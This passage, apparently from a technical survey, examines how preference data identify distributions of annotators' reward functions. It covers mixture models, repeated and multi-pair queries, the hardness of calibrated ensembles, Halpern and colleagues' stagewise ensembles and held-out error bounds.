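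In 2012 the economists Jeremy Fox, Kyoo il Kim, Stephen Ryan and Patrick Bajari proved that choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of β. Chidambaram and colleagues restate their theorem, which has these conditions:

- Scores are linear in known features, and the noise is exactly logistic.
- The features take every value in some region around zero, so the data include near-ties of every kind.
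- People's coefficients are unrelated to the prompts and responses they see.
- Extreme coefficients are rare enough that the averages of their powers, called moments, determine the distribution. Normal distributions satisfy this.

The third condition fails if annotators write their own prompts, as they did for HH-RLHF.

The linear model is essential here. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. In one population, half of the people rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. The rankings of any three responses occur in the same proportions in both populations, so even complete rankings of three cannot distinguish the populations. The data do not show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Under a linear model, choices among other responses can supply this information,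 because the same coefficients determine all of a person's choices.

### Identification is not a rate

The theorem assumes that the developer knows every choice share exactly. It guarantees that two different populations differ in some share, but the difference may be tiny.

The population with z = 1 above has the same average score gap and average squared gap as one in which half of the people are indifferent, a quarter score A 1.41 points above the others, and a quarter score it 1.41 points below. A's share is 36.6% in the first population and 36.2% in the second, so telling them apart with 95% reliability takes about 177,000 choices. If the developer could write responses that differ three times as much, the shares would be 46.7% and 41.1%, and about 870 choices would be enough. The theorem covers both cases. Populations that differ in subtler ways can require arbitrarily many choices.

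### Sorting people into types

Chidambaram and colleagues fit a distribution with a fixed number of types using expectation–maximisation, a standard iterative method. They train a separate language model for each type and use its probabilities as a reward function.

The first step calculates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type. It multiplies the type's current weight by the probability that the type's model gives to the annotator's answers, then rescales the results to sum to one across types. The second step sets each type's weight to the average of these probabilities across annotators and retrains each type's model, counting each answer in proportion to the probability that its annotator belongs to that type.

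Suppose two types are equally common, and someone makes a choice that people of the first type make 80% of the time and people of the second type make 30% of the time. That person has a 73% chance of belonging to the first type. Three such choices would raise it to 95%. With one choice per person, most assignments remain uncertain, and the method has to find the types from patterns across many people. It may also stop at a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess.

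Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on the three simulated personalities from the previous section, with each user choosing once from either two or three phrases. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly by the best model for each personality.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
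| Several models, choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Several models, choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Personalities known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Adding a third option helps with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but closes less than a third of the gap to the models trained on known personalities, which also had more data. Part of the improvement may be unrelated to identifiability, because choosing one phrase from three gives two pairwise results, while choosing from a pair gives only one.

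### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

Repeating a question to the same person separates lasting disagreement from chance. The previous section measured lasting disagreement by τ, the variance between people in their average answer, where an answer is +1 or −1. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ equals the covariance between one person's two answers to the same pair. An equivalent formula is

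$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

where the first D is the chance that two random people give different answers, and the second is the chance that one person gives different answers when asked twice.

On a pair that splits 63–37, two random people disagree 46.6% of the time. If people contradict themselves 10% of the time when asked again, τ is 0.73, so most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. If they also contradict themselves 46.6% of the time, τ is zero and everyone has the same probability of choosing each option.

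A "no preference" button directly measures α, the share of the time that people have no preference. Anonymous answers already show which way the population leans, so the two additions together determine all three quantities.

The formula for τ assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know the person's preferences. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more consistent than they are, which makes τ too high.

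Saravanan and colleagues' estimate of τ for a pair uses R people who answer twice and S anonymous single answers. The chance that it is off by more than ε is at most

$$2e^{-R\varepsilon^2/8} + 2e^{-S\varepsilon^2/32}$$

They apply this to a developer who sets a threshold for τ and another for α. If α is above its threshold, the developer asks again or lets people abstain. Otherwise, a high τ calls for personalising and a low τ for averaging out the noise. The margin is the smallest distance between any pair's true value and the corresponding threshold. For 100 pairs, a margin of 0.1 and a 95% chance of getting every decision right, their formulas give these numbers:

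| Data for each pair | Published formula | Without unnecessary slack |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer twice | 30,057 | 7,515 |
| Anonymous single answers | 120,227 | 30,057 |
| Answers with a "no preference" option | 1,879 | 470 |

The published formula gives 18.2 million answers for all 100 pairs. It keeps every error below half the margin, although errors just below the full margin would still give the right decisions. Allowing these larger errors divides the number of answers needed by four.

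Even those numbers are higher than necessary, because people who answer twice also provide the single answers that would otherwise be collected anonymously. By the usual normal approximation, each pair needs about 1,200 people who answer twice and 300 answers with a "no preference" option, or roughly 270,000 answers in total. The same people can judge all 100 pairs, because the calculation doesn't require the errors on different pairs to be independent. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, where the margin was 0.13, the combined data led to reliable decisions with at most 64 repeats and 64 answers with a "no preference" option per pair, alongside 512 anonymous answers.

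Coarse ratings of single responses are another source of information. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) assume that the reward people get from a response follows a normal distribution, with a mean and a spread that differ between responses. Pairwise shares can't determine the scale of these rewards, because they stay the same if all the means and spreads double. Two yes-or-no ratings can. Suppose a response counts as acceptable if its reward is above 0 and good if it is above 1. If 84% of people call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the mean and spread must both be 1. If 69% call it acceptable instead, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

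This works only if everyone uses the same thresholds. The ratings in the experiments came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the experiments did not test whether people use the same thresholds.

### Two different questions per person

Asking people the same question repeatedly shows how much of their disagreement on that pair lasts, but not whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Finding that out requires answers to different pairs from the same person.

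*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of coefficients. The result requires that rewards be linear and that, for any chosen direction, the developer can write two responses whose embeddings differ in that direction.

The case of two qualities, thoroughness and politeness, shows why two answers per person are enough. Each person's coefficients point in some direction in a plane, and a comparison divides the plane in half. Turning the dividing line by 10 degrees moves the people in a 10-degree wedge from "no" to "yes" and the people in the opposite wedge from "yes" to "no". If each person answers only one question, the number of "yes" answers changes by the difference between the numbers of people in the two wedges, so opposed groups cancel out. Asking the same people both questions shows which wedge, if either, each person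 is in.

Eighteen such pairs of questions cover the full circle. If people are spread evenly, each wedge contains 2.8% of them, and estimating each wedge's share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes roughly 19,000 people in total.

The number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so this approach becomes impractical. The paper's guarantees therefore concern moments, such as the average coefficients and the averages of their products. The number of people needed to estimate a given moment grows only polynomially with the length of the embedding and with 1/error. But an embedding of 4,096 numbers has 8.4 million different products of two coefficients.

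The paper also proves that one comparison per person is enough to recover the average coefficients. This does not contradict the earlier result that average reward is unidentifiable, because the paper gives everyone's coefficients the same length, so nobody's preferences can be a thousand times stronger than anyone else's. One comparison per person can also identify the whole distribution if people respond only when they strongly prefer one option.

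### When a few answers are not enough

Without a linear model, two answers per person reveal much less. Suppose each person picks the shorter of two responses with their own probability q, and the developer wants to know how q varies across the population. If m people each answer t such questions, the answers reveal only the first t moments of q (the averages of q, q², ..., q^t), however large m is.

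Consider two populations:

- Half of the people pick the shorter response 25% of the time, and half pick it 75% of the time.
- One person in eight always picks the shorter response, one in eight never does, and the rest flip a coin.

The first three moments are the same in both populations, so three answers per person can't distinguish them, however many people are asked. With four answers each, 46.9% of people in the first population split their answers three to one, compared with 37.5% in the second. About 300 people giving four answers each are enough to distinguish the two populations with 95% reliability.

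Estimating the distribution by using each person's observed fraction in place of q exaggerates the differences between people. If everyone answers four times by flipping a coin, one person in eight still gives four identical answers. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that the distribution can be estimated accurately even when each person's q cannot.

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, measure the error by how far people would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. Using the observed fractions as the estimate gives an error of order 1/√t, no matter how many people take part. Choosing the distribution that makes the observed answers most probable reduces the error to order 1/√(t log m) over a wide range of t. With a million people, √(log m) is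 only about 3.7, so the error falls slowly as the population grows.

Smoothness makes the problem easier. Lee and Kennedy (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters*, study how well one can estimate the density of q at a given point. They find three regimes:

- If t is below about log m, the error is of order 1/t^s, where s measures the smoothness of the density. More people cannot reduce it.
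- For intermediate t, both more people and more answers per person help.
- Once t reaches the order of m^(2/(2s+1)), the error is as small as if the developer knew every person's q exactly, up to a constant factor. More answers per person no longer improve the rate.

For a million people, the first regime ends at about 14 answers per person. If the density has a bounded slope (s = 1), the last regime begins at around 10,000 answers per person. If its second derivative is also bounded (s = 2), the last regime begins at around 250. These figures ignore constant factors.

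This limit applies here because every question measures the same q. The two-comparison theorem avoids it because it assumes that the developer can vary the questions in every direction and knows how the coefficients determine the answers.

### More people or more answers from each

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analyse how to divide a budget between m people and t answers each. For one fixed model, the gap between its average loss on the data and its average loss on the population is, with probability 1 − δ, at most about

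$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{t} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

plus a smaller term. V_within is the variance of the loss across one person's answers, averaged over people, and V_between is the variance of the average loss between people. More answers per person reduce only the first variance.

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01, and the budget is 10,000 answers. Then the full bound at 95% probability is as follows.

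| People | Answers each | Gap at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |

Unlimited answers from the same 100 people would only reduce the gap to 0.042.

Barreto and colleagues conclude that a developer should ideally collect one answer per person. This is good advice for measuring the average loss of a given model, but not for learning how people differ. The bound covers only the gap between the two losses, and doesn't show whether the data are enough to find a good personalised model. If everyone answers only once, recording identities adds nothing, and pairwise data again can't identify the distribution. Learning it therefore takes at least two answers per person, and usually more.

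### Shared reward functions

Learning a separate reward function for everyone would require thousands of answers from each person. A common solution is to assume that all of them are weighted sums of the same k functions. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, a 2026 paper on interpreting such models, person u gives a response the score

$$r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)^\top V w_u$$

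Here e(x, y) is the embedding, the k columns of V define the shared functions, and w_u holds the person's k weights. Each person adds up the weighted scores and then makes one choice, unlike in a calibrated ensemble.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved early guarantees for this approach in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. They bound how much reward a person loses because the language model trained for them is not the best one. The square of this loss has two main parts. One comes from errors in the shared functions and falls as the total number of answers, mt, grows. The other comes from errors in the person's own weights and is of order k/t, so other people's answers don't reduce it.

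Sharing functions across people takes much less data than learning a separate linear function for each person, because there are fewer coefficients to learn. With 1,000 people, eight shared functions and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, there are about 41,000 coefficients instead of 4.1 million.

The guarantee requires people's weights to vary in all k directions. If everyone cared equally about politeness, for example, the data could not separate politeness from the other qualities they value. The guarantee also requires the shared functions to be expressive enough to represent everyone's preferences.

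Park and colleagues also prove that no method can always keep the loss below the order of √(k/t). In the worst case, halving the loss takes four times as many answers from each person. *One for All*, a 2022 paper on learning from several users, studies a related model in which people prefer responses closer to their own ideal and all measure distance in the same way. The required comparisons divide in the same way. With ten features, the shared measure of distance has 55 unknown numbers, and comparisons from 100 people can be pooled to find them. Each person's ideal has another ten unknowns that only that person's comparisons can determine, so even exact measurements would require at least ten comparisons per person.

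The worst case assumes that the best responses are nearly tied. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) simulated 10, 50 and 100 users, each with 100 possible responses to every prompt, and found that the average loss fell exponentially with the sample size. With a limited set of responses, small errors in the scores don't matter once the best response has the highest score.

Adding a new person to a trained system takes fewer comparisons because the shared functions are already known. Freedman (2026) reports in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that Shenfeld and colleagues inferred a user's weights from as few as ten comparisons. Ten answers can form only 1,024 patterns, while eight weights with ten possible values each have 100 million combinations. So ten answers may be enough for useful predictions, but they cannot determine the weights precisely.

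The benefit of learning types is sometimes small even with many answers per person. In a second experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues used national opinion polls to simulate 1,500 people from four countries, with 32 answers each. The best model for each country predicted 73.5% of choices on average, compared with 73.0% for one model trained on everyone. It was more accurate than the single model for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

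### Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models

Anonymous pairs can sometimes identify the types if there are only a few and each follows a Bradley–Terry model. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that, with at least five items, two types are generically identifiable from the share of answers favoring each item in every pair. "Generically" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible scores and weights, just as a line has zero area in a plane.

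Four items are too few because they give only six pairwise shares for seven unknowns. Each type has three free scores, since only score differences matter, and the two types' weights add one more unknown. Five items give ten shares for nine unknowns. By the same count, eight types would need at least 17 items, although having enough shares does not guarantee a unique solution.

Two equally common types with opposite scores are one of the exceptions, since they split every pair 50–50. Populations close to an exception are identifiable in principle but very hard to learn, and the theorem gives no sample size. Suppose the opposed types make up 51% and 49% of the population, and each scores the two items in a pair one point apart. That pair then splits 50.46% to 49.54%. It takes about 32,000 labels to tell which item is chosen more often, and far more to separate the size of the groups from the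 strength of their preferences.

It also concerns a fixed set of items, which people compare in every combination. A chat assistant's dataset instead contains many prompts, often with a single pair of responses each. The developer then needs a model that links a type's scores on one prompt to its scores on another.

### Mixtures of rankings and MoPLEx

Rankings contain more information than separate pairs, because all parts of a ranking come from the same person. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The model assumes a person picks a favourite, choosing each item with probability proportional to e raised to its score, then picks a favourite from the rest in the same way until every item is ranked.

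Li and colleagues adapt a 2016 result by Zhao and colleagues to show that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses are not always enough to identify a mixture of k types. With two types, annotators may therefore need to rank four responses, and with eight types they may need to rank 16, which few would do carefully.

Their algorithm, MoPLEx, lengthens the rankings without further annotation by generating extra responses with the base model and placing them below all the responses that annotators ranked. It then fits the types by expectation–maximisation, estimating some of the scores from gradients to save computing time. Li and colleagues prove that the mixture becomes identifiable if there are at least k extra responses and each type gives every extra response a different score.

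The proof does not quite cover the procedure. With four ranked and four generated responses, there are 1,680 ways to fill the top four places in order. The proof assumes that the developer knows how often each of these orderings occurs, including those in which a generated response beats a ranked one. MoPLEx always puts the generated responses last, so its data can contain only 24 of them. Putting the generated responses last is also sometimes wrong. When Li and colleagues scored them with trained reward models, about 81% scored below the existing responses. They give no bound on the number of rankings needed.

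The empirical results are strong. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used four criteria for judging responses, such as helpfulness and honesty, as the "types" and kept only prompts on which the criteria produced different rankings. In another, the types were 12 demographic profiles, and the data consisted only of pairwise comparisons.

| Method | Rankings assigned to the right type (4 criteria) | Pairs ordered correctly (4 criteria) | Rankings assigned to the right type (12 profiles) | Pairs ordered correctly (12 profiles) |
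|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of Bradley–Terry models | 27% | 58–61% | 18–20% | 50–53% |
| MoPLEx | 71% | 75% | 57% | 76% |

Guessing would assign 25% of rankings to the right one of four criteria, so the earlier methods barely found the types at all.

Solving the identifiability problem explains only part of the improvement. Without the generated responses, MoPLEx still ordered 71% of pairs correctly on the four criteria, although rankings of four responses are too short to guarantee that four types can be identified. A single Plackett–Luce model with generated responses reached 66%. The language model probably supplies much of the missing information, because the same parameters must fit rankings on thousands of prompts, whereas the theory lets the scores on each set of responses take any values.

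### Assuming the wrong number of types

All the mixture methods require the developer to choose the number of types. If the developer chooses too few, some error remains no matter how much data they collect. For example, suppose there are three types with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, each type favours the first response half of the time, and their answers are uncorrelated. An ensemble that keeps only the first two types has a calibration error of at least 0.023, which corresponds to a typical gap of 15 percentage points, even with the best possible weights.

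With too many types, the predicted shares can still be right, but the types lose their meaning. Splitting a type with a weight of 0.40 into two identical types of 0.20 changes no probability, so the data cannot distinguish the two descriptions. In a finite sample, the extra types may also fit chance patterns.

Park and colleagues' bound for sorting people into K clusters includes both effects. One term measures how much people differ from others in their cluster, and it shrinks as K grows. Another is of order kK/t, up to logarithms, so doubling the number of clusters requires about twice as many answers from each person to keep this term the same. Recruiting more people does not reduce it, partly because the proof has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters. The guarantee depends on the fourth root of these terms, which makes it much weaker than the one for individual weights.

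When Li and colleagues let MoPLEx fit more types than the 12 in the demographic dataset, its accuracy did not improve noticeably. They knew there were 12 because they had selected the profiles themselves. A real population may have no correct number of types, since preferences can vary continuously, as Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge when discussing their own method. In that case, the fitted types are a convenient summary, and their weights depend partly on how many types the developer chose.

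## Finding an ensemble and checking it on held-out data

With enough data, a developer can tell how well any ensemble fits the population, but still has to find a good one. Ten responses to one prompt can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and neural networks can represent infinitely many reward functions. Finding an exactly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt when every preference share is known. Halpern and colleagues therefore train their ensembles with a heuristic. Their evidence that it works comes from prompts they held out of training.

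### Exact calibration is hard

With three responses, we can easily check whether any mixture of rankings produces a given table of shares. No ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A at once, so the shares of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A can add up to at most 200%. For example, all three shares can be 66.6%, but they can't all be 66.7%. With up to five responses, it is enough to check this limit for every choice of A, B and C. With six or more, the table must also satisfy other kinds of limits, and nobody has a complete list of them for large numbers of responses.

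Halpern and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard. If an algorithm could solve it in polynomial time (time that grows like a fixed power of the input size), thousands of other problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm could be solved in polynomial time too. The proof uses one of these problems, minimum feedback arc set, where the task is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest results in a list of results such as "A beat B", which may contain cycles.

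The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a fast test could tell whether some mixture of rankings produces a given table of shares.
2. Treat each table for m responses as a point with m(m − 1)/2 coordinates, one per pair. The possible tables form a solid shape whose corners are the tables of single rankings.
3. By a theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, a fast test for whether a point lies in such a shape gives a fast way to minimise any weighted sum of the coordinates over it, to any chosen precision. The shape must not be too flat or too large. This one contains a ball of radius 1/(2m) and fits inside a ball of radius m.
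4. The number of contradicted results is a weighted sum of this kind, plus a constant. Its minimum lies at a corner, so it belongs to a single ranking and is a whole number. An answer with an error below one half, rounded, is therefore exact.

A fast test would thus solve minimum feedback arc set.

Shares from a population of consistent people always have a matching ensemble, but knowing this does not make the ensemble easier to find. If a fast method could find a matching ensemble whenever one exists, anyone could turn it into the fast test of step 1 by running it on an arbitrary table, stopping it at its time limit and checking the output.

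### A small average error is feasible

Almanza and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for a similar-looking problem. It takes the shares for every pair of items in a finite set and finds a mixture of rankings whose average absolute gap from those shares is nearly the smallest possible.

They write the search as a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. The program has one unknown weight for every ranking, and there are far too many rankings to list. Every linear program has a dual, a second program that swaps the roles of variables and constraints and has the same optimal value. Here the dual has only about one variable per pair, but it has one constraint per ranking.

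The ellipsoid method can solve the dual without listing its constraints, as long as we have a way to find a constraint that the current guess violates. Finding one is again the minimum feedback arc set problem, with a weight on each result. Almanza and colleagues solve this problem approximately with a 1999 algorithm by Frieze and Kannan, whose precision depends on a parameter δ. The rankings found during these searches are enough to build a mixture whose average gap is at most 2δ above the minimum.

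For a fixed δ, the running time grows polynomially with the number of items, but it includes a term of roughly 2 to the power 1/δ². Ignoring constants, that is 2^100 steps at δ = 0.1. Halpern and colleagues' reduction needs an error smaller than half of one result, out of up to m(m − 1)/2 results, so δ would have to be of order 1/m². At that precision the algorithm would take longer than trying every ranking, so the two findings are compatible. An exact method has to reject the table with three shares of 66.7%, but an approximate one can return a mixture that is off by 0.03 percentage points per pair.

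Using the average gap also matters because Almanza and colleagues prove that minimising the largest gap on any pair is NP-hard. Their guarantee on the mean absolute gap carries over to calibration error, which is the mean squared gap, because no gap exceeds 1 and squaring therefore never increases it. If the shares come from a population of rankings, the mixture has a calibration error of at most 2δ.

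In the experiments, a heuristic called RUMRUNNER replaces the ellipsoid method. It starts with a single ranking and finds the best weights for the rankings collected so far. The dual solution shows which pairs still need correcting, and a local search looks for a ranking that would help correct them. The program adds that ranking, refits all the weights and repeats until the search finds no such ranking.

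RUMRUNNER recovered most of the real tables exactly, including those from elections, and the largest average error on any dataset was about 0.001. When the error is zero, the result is optimal. Otherwise, confirming that the local search missed nothing requires solving a feedback arc set problem exactly. For a dataset of 35 items, this problem reduced to 28 items and took less than a minute to solve. For one with 100 items, the exact method would need about 10^32 steps. On held-out comparisons, the mixtures predicted about as well as two earlier models that can represent cyclic majorities.

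These methods need a fixed list of items and the shares for its pairs. A language model keeps producing new responses, and a ranking of old ones doesn't show where a new one belongs. A reward function can score any text, but finding the best reward function means searching over billions of parameters.

### Training one reward function at a time

Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble by adapting forward stagewise additive modelling, a standard statistical technique that adds one component at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

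The first function is a fine-tuned language model whose output layer is replaced with one that produces a single score. It is then trained on the observed shares. Counting a vote as 0 or 1 gives no gradient to follow, so the logistic (sigmoid) function σ replaces the 0-or-1 vote. The training loss is the squared difference between the observed share and σ of the score gap.

**Residuals.** For each training pair, they subtract the current ensemble's predicted share from the observed share:

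$$\varepsilon_j = p - \hat p_{j-1}$$

**Next function.** A fresh copy of the starting model learns to match the residuals, by minimising the average of

$$\big(\varepsilon_j - \sigma(r_j(x,y_1) - r_j(x,y_2))\big)^2$$

The algorithm adds the new function and refits all the weights to minimise the squared error on the training pairs. It then repeats the process with the new residuals until it reaches a fixed number of functions or the error on a validation set stops falling.

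The loss for later functions depends on which response comes first, because swapping the responses turns ε into −ε and σ into 1 − σ. The loss averaged over both orders is lowest when σ equals 1/2 + ε. If the ensemble already predicts a pair correctly, this averaged loss therefore doesn't push the new function to favour either response.

The four pairs from the first worked example, with preference shares of 0.63, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.95, show how this could work. Suppose each new function can follow the signs of the residuals exactly.

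| Functions | Pairs on which the new function prefers the first response | Weights after refitting | Predicted shares | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.107 |
| 2 | none | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.72 on every pair | 0.029 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 0.565, 0.125, 0.31 | 0.565, 0.875, 0.565, 0.875 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | 0.495, 0.055, 0.31, 0.14 | 0.635, 0.805, 0.495, 0.945 | 0.00003 |

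The second function is the reverse of the first. An ideal second step always produces this reversal, because a single function assigns 100% of the vote to the option it ranks higher and so can only overstate that option's support. Most of the improvement in the table comes from the reversed function, which offsets this overstatement but doesn't represent anyone's view.

The trained ensembles evidently behave differently, since Halpern and colleagues describe the members as loosely correlated rather than opposed. They may have computed the residuals from sigmoid values instead of votes, or training may not have followed the residuals closely. They also say that residuals can exceed 1, which is impossible if the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the refitting may not have enforced those limits.

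Building an ensemble in stages need not make it less accurate. A standard argument about greedy methods, which is not in the paper, starts with k − 1 functions whose error is at most 1/(4(k − 1)). Multiply their weights by 1 − 1/k and give the remaining 1/k to the reward function of a random annotator. The expected error is then

$$\left(1-\frac1k\right)^2 \mathcal L_{k-1} + \frac{1}{k^2}\,\mathbb E\big[p^\star(1-p^\star)\big] \;\le\; \frac{k-1}{4k^2} + \frac{1}{4k^2} = \frac{1}{4k}$$

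The best available function does at least as well as a random one, so a method that always added the best function would match the sampling bound at every ensemble size.

For a single prompt, finding the best addition is again a weighted feedback arc set problem. For a neural network, gradient descent finds a function, but there is no guarantee of how close it is to the best one. The generalisation theorem applies to whichever ensemble results, provided the weights are valid, but it does not bound how much better another ensemble would have been.

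### The four-dataset experiments

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward functions on each of four public datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B.

| Dataset | Compared pairs | Labels per pair | Training and test prompts | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 4,791 and 532 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 9,402 and 1,000 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 10,000 and 1,000 | 74% |
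| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 729 and 845 | 84% |

The figure for HelpSteer2 probably counts responses, since the dataset has 11,000 prompts with two responses each. Its annotators rated each response separately, and the researchers turned the helpfulness ratings into votes. Most comparisons in the Reddit data have a single label, so the researchers kept only those with at least two. For that dataset, they also started with a model already trained with RLHF.

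Each function made one pass through the data in batches of up to 512 pairs. On MultiPref, full batches would give each function only about 17 updates. That may help explain why eight billion parameters did not simply memorise the votes. (One sentence in the main text describes the older parameters as frozen, but the appendix says that training updated all of them.)

On every dataset, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower error on held-out prompts than the best possible single function that answers yes or no. The gains flattened at about six functions.

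To see whether the functions differed, the researchers generated 100 varied responses to each of 50 new prompts and had every function rank them. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 on average for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means two functions order 30% of pairs differently. The functions trained on Reddit summaries, the smallest and narrowest dataset, were the most alike.

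A low correlation can come from different viewpoints or from noise, since a function that scored responses at random would have a τ of about zero with all the others. Training several functions on the same target from different random starting points would show how much they vary by chance.

The sample outputs suggest modest differences between the functions. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five functions shown selected cautious, neutral answers that differed in tone and emphasis. For a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth functions selected the same response out of 100. The researchers chose these prompts by hand.

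### How demanding the baseline is

The baseline always predicts 100% support for the response that won the test vote. If a fraction q of annotators are in the minority on a pair, its squared error is q². Always predicting 50% gives

$$\left(\tfrac12 - q\right)^2 = q^2 + \tfrac14 - q$$

So always predicting 50% beats the baseline whenever the average minority share is above 25%. The comparison below holds if the test prompts resemble the rest of each dataset.

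| Dataset | Average minority | Error of a constant 50%, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 37% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 26% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 24% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit summaries | 16% | 0.09 higher |

On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an ensemble that gives equal weight to a function and its reverse would therefore pass the test, even though it predicts 50% everywhere and has learned nothing about people's preferences. The results on the other two datasets are better evidence that the ensembles learned something, but hedging can account for part of the gain there too. On the Reddit data, giving the baseline's reverse 16% of the weight would lower the baseline's error by 0.026.

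A fairer baseline would be a single model that outputs probabilities. A Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares can predict a share such as 63% directly from its sigmoid. The first stage of Halpern and colleagues' procedure already trains such a model, so the comparison would take no extra training. An ensemble might still predict vote shares better, because it can represent more patterns of shares, but the published comparison doesn't settle this.

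No later study appears to have repeated these experiments or compared the ensembles with a single probabilistic model on the same held-out shares. The closest is the 2026 work on anchor ratings by Fang and colleagues, who cite pairwise-calibrated ensembles but do not test one. They trained single models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and HelpSteer3, and measured their squared error on two benchmarks that record one preferred response per pair. These are the results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref:

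| Model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on vote shares | 0.209 | 0.236 |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority labels | 0.194 | 0.295 |
| Normally distributed rewards | 0.201 | 0.242 |
| Normally distributed rewards with anchor ratings (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 0.167 | 0.239 |

Predicting 50% for every pair would score 0.25. On PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences, the model trained on majority labels did worse than that, as one would expect if majority labels exaggerate the support for popular responses. The other three models scored only slightly better than 0.25. But with one vote per pair, even a perfect prediction of the shares has a large squared error, so these scores do not show how far the models' predictions are from the true shares. On RewardBench, where each pair has a correct answer, training on majority labels did better than training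 on shares.

The autoraters that Li and colleagues trained are the other main alternative. A language model produced the labels used to test them, so their errors cannot be compared with results on Halpern and colleagues' datasets.

### The guarantee from held-out data

Once training is over and the ensemble is fixed, Hoeffding's inequality applies to its errors on held-out pairs. With N independent test pairs, the average squared error is within

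$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2N}}$$

of its expected value with 95% probability. For 1,000 pairs this is 0.043. Unlike the bound for training data, this margin does not depend on the VC dimension or the number of functions.

Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, so a safe approach is to average the errors within each prompt and use the number of prompts, rather than pairs, as the sample size. The last column below gives a margin that holds for eight ensembles at once, which matters if a developer tries every size from one to eight and reports the best.

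| Test prompts | Margin for one ensemble | Margin for eight ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| 532 (MultiPref) | 0.059 | 0.074 |
| 845 (Reddit summaries) | 0.047 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 (PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2) | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

The measured error includes the noise from having few labels per pair, which repeated labels allow the developer to subtract. An upper limit on the calibration error needs no such correction, because the noise only adds to the measured error on average. If an ensemble has a test error of 0.06 on 1,000 independent pairs, its calibration error is at most 0.099 with 95% confidence. (A one-sided limit uses a slightly smaller margin, 0.039.)

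Hoeffding's inequality allows for squared errors that swing between 0 and 1 from one pair to the next, which rarely happens with a reasonable ensemble. The empirical Bernstein bound refines it by using the observed variation in squared error between pairs. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.07, the margin falls from 0.039 to 0.015, and the upper limit from 0.099 to 0.075.

The guarantee assumes that the developer did not use the test pairs to choose the ensemble, its size or its training settings, or that the margin accounts for every candidate tried. Like the generalisation theorem, it also assumes that the test prompts, responses and annotators are drawn at random from the sources the guarantee is meant to cover. Reusing the same few annotators makes the margin too small.

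The margin also applies only to the overall average. If 100 of 1,000 test prompts concern religion, the margin for those prompts is 0.136, so errors on that topic could be large even when the overall result is good.

### Checking a claim of calibration

In much of machine learning, "calibrated" has a weaker meaning than in Halpern and colleagues' definition. A model counts as calibrated if, among all the pairs for which it predicts 70%, the average share is 70%. A model that always predicts 50% passes this test if the order of the responses is random.

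*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) separates the two meanings by grouping items with similar predictions and splitting the squared error into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution} + \text{spread}$$

Miscalibration is the squared gap between the average prediction and the average share in each group. Resolution measures how much the average share differs between groups, and spread is the variance of the shares over all items. The formula is exact when all predictions in a group are equal.

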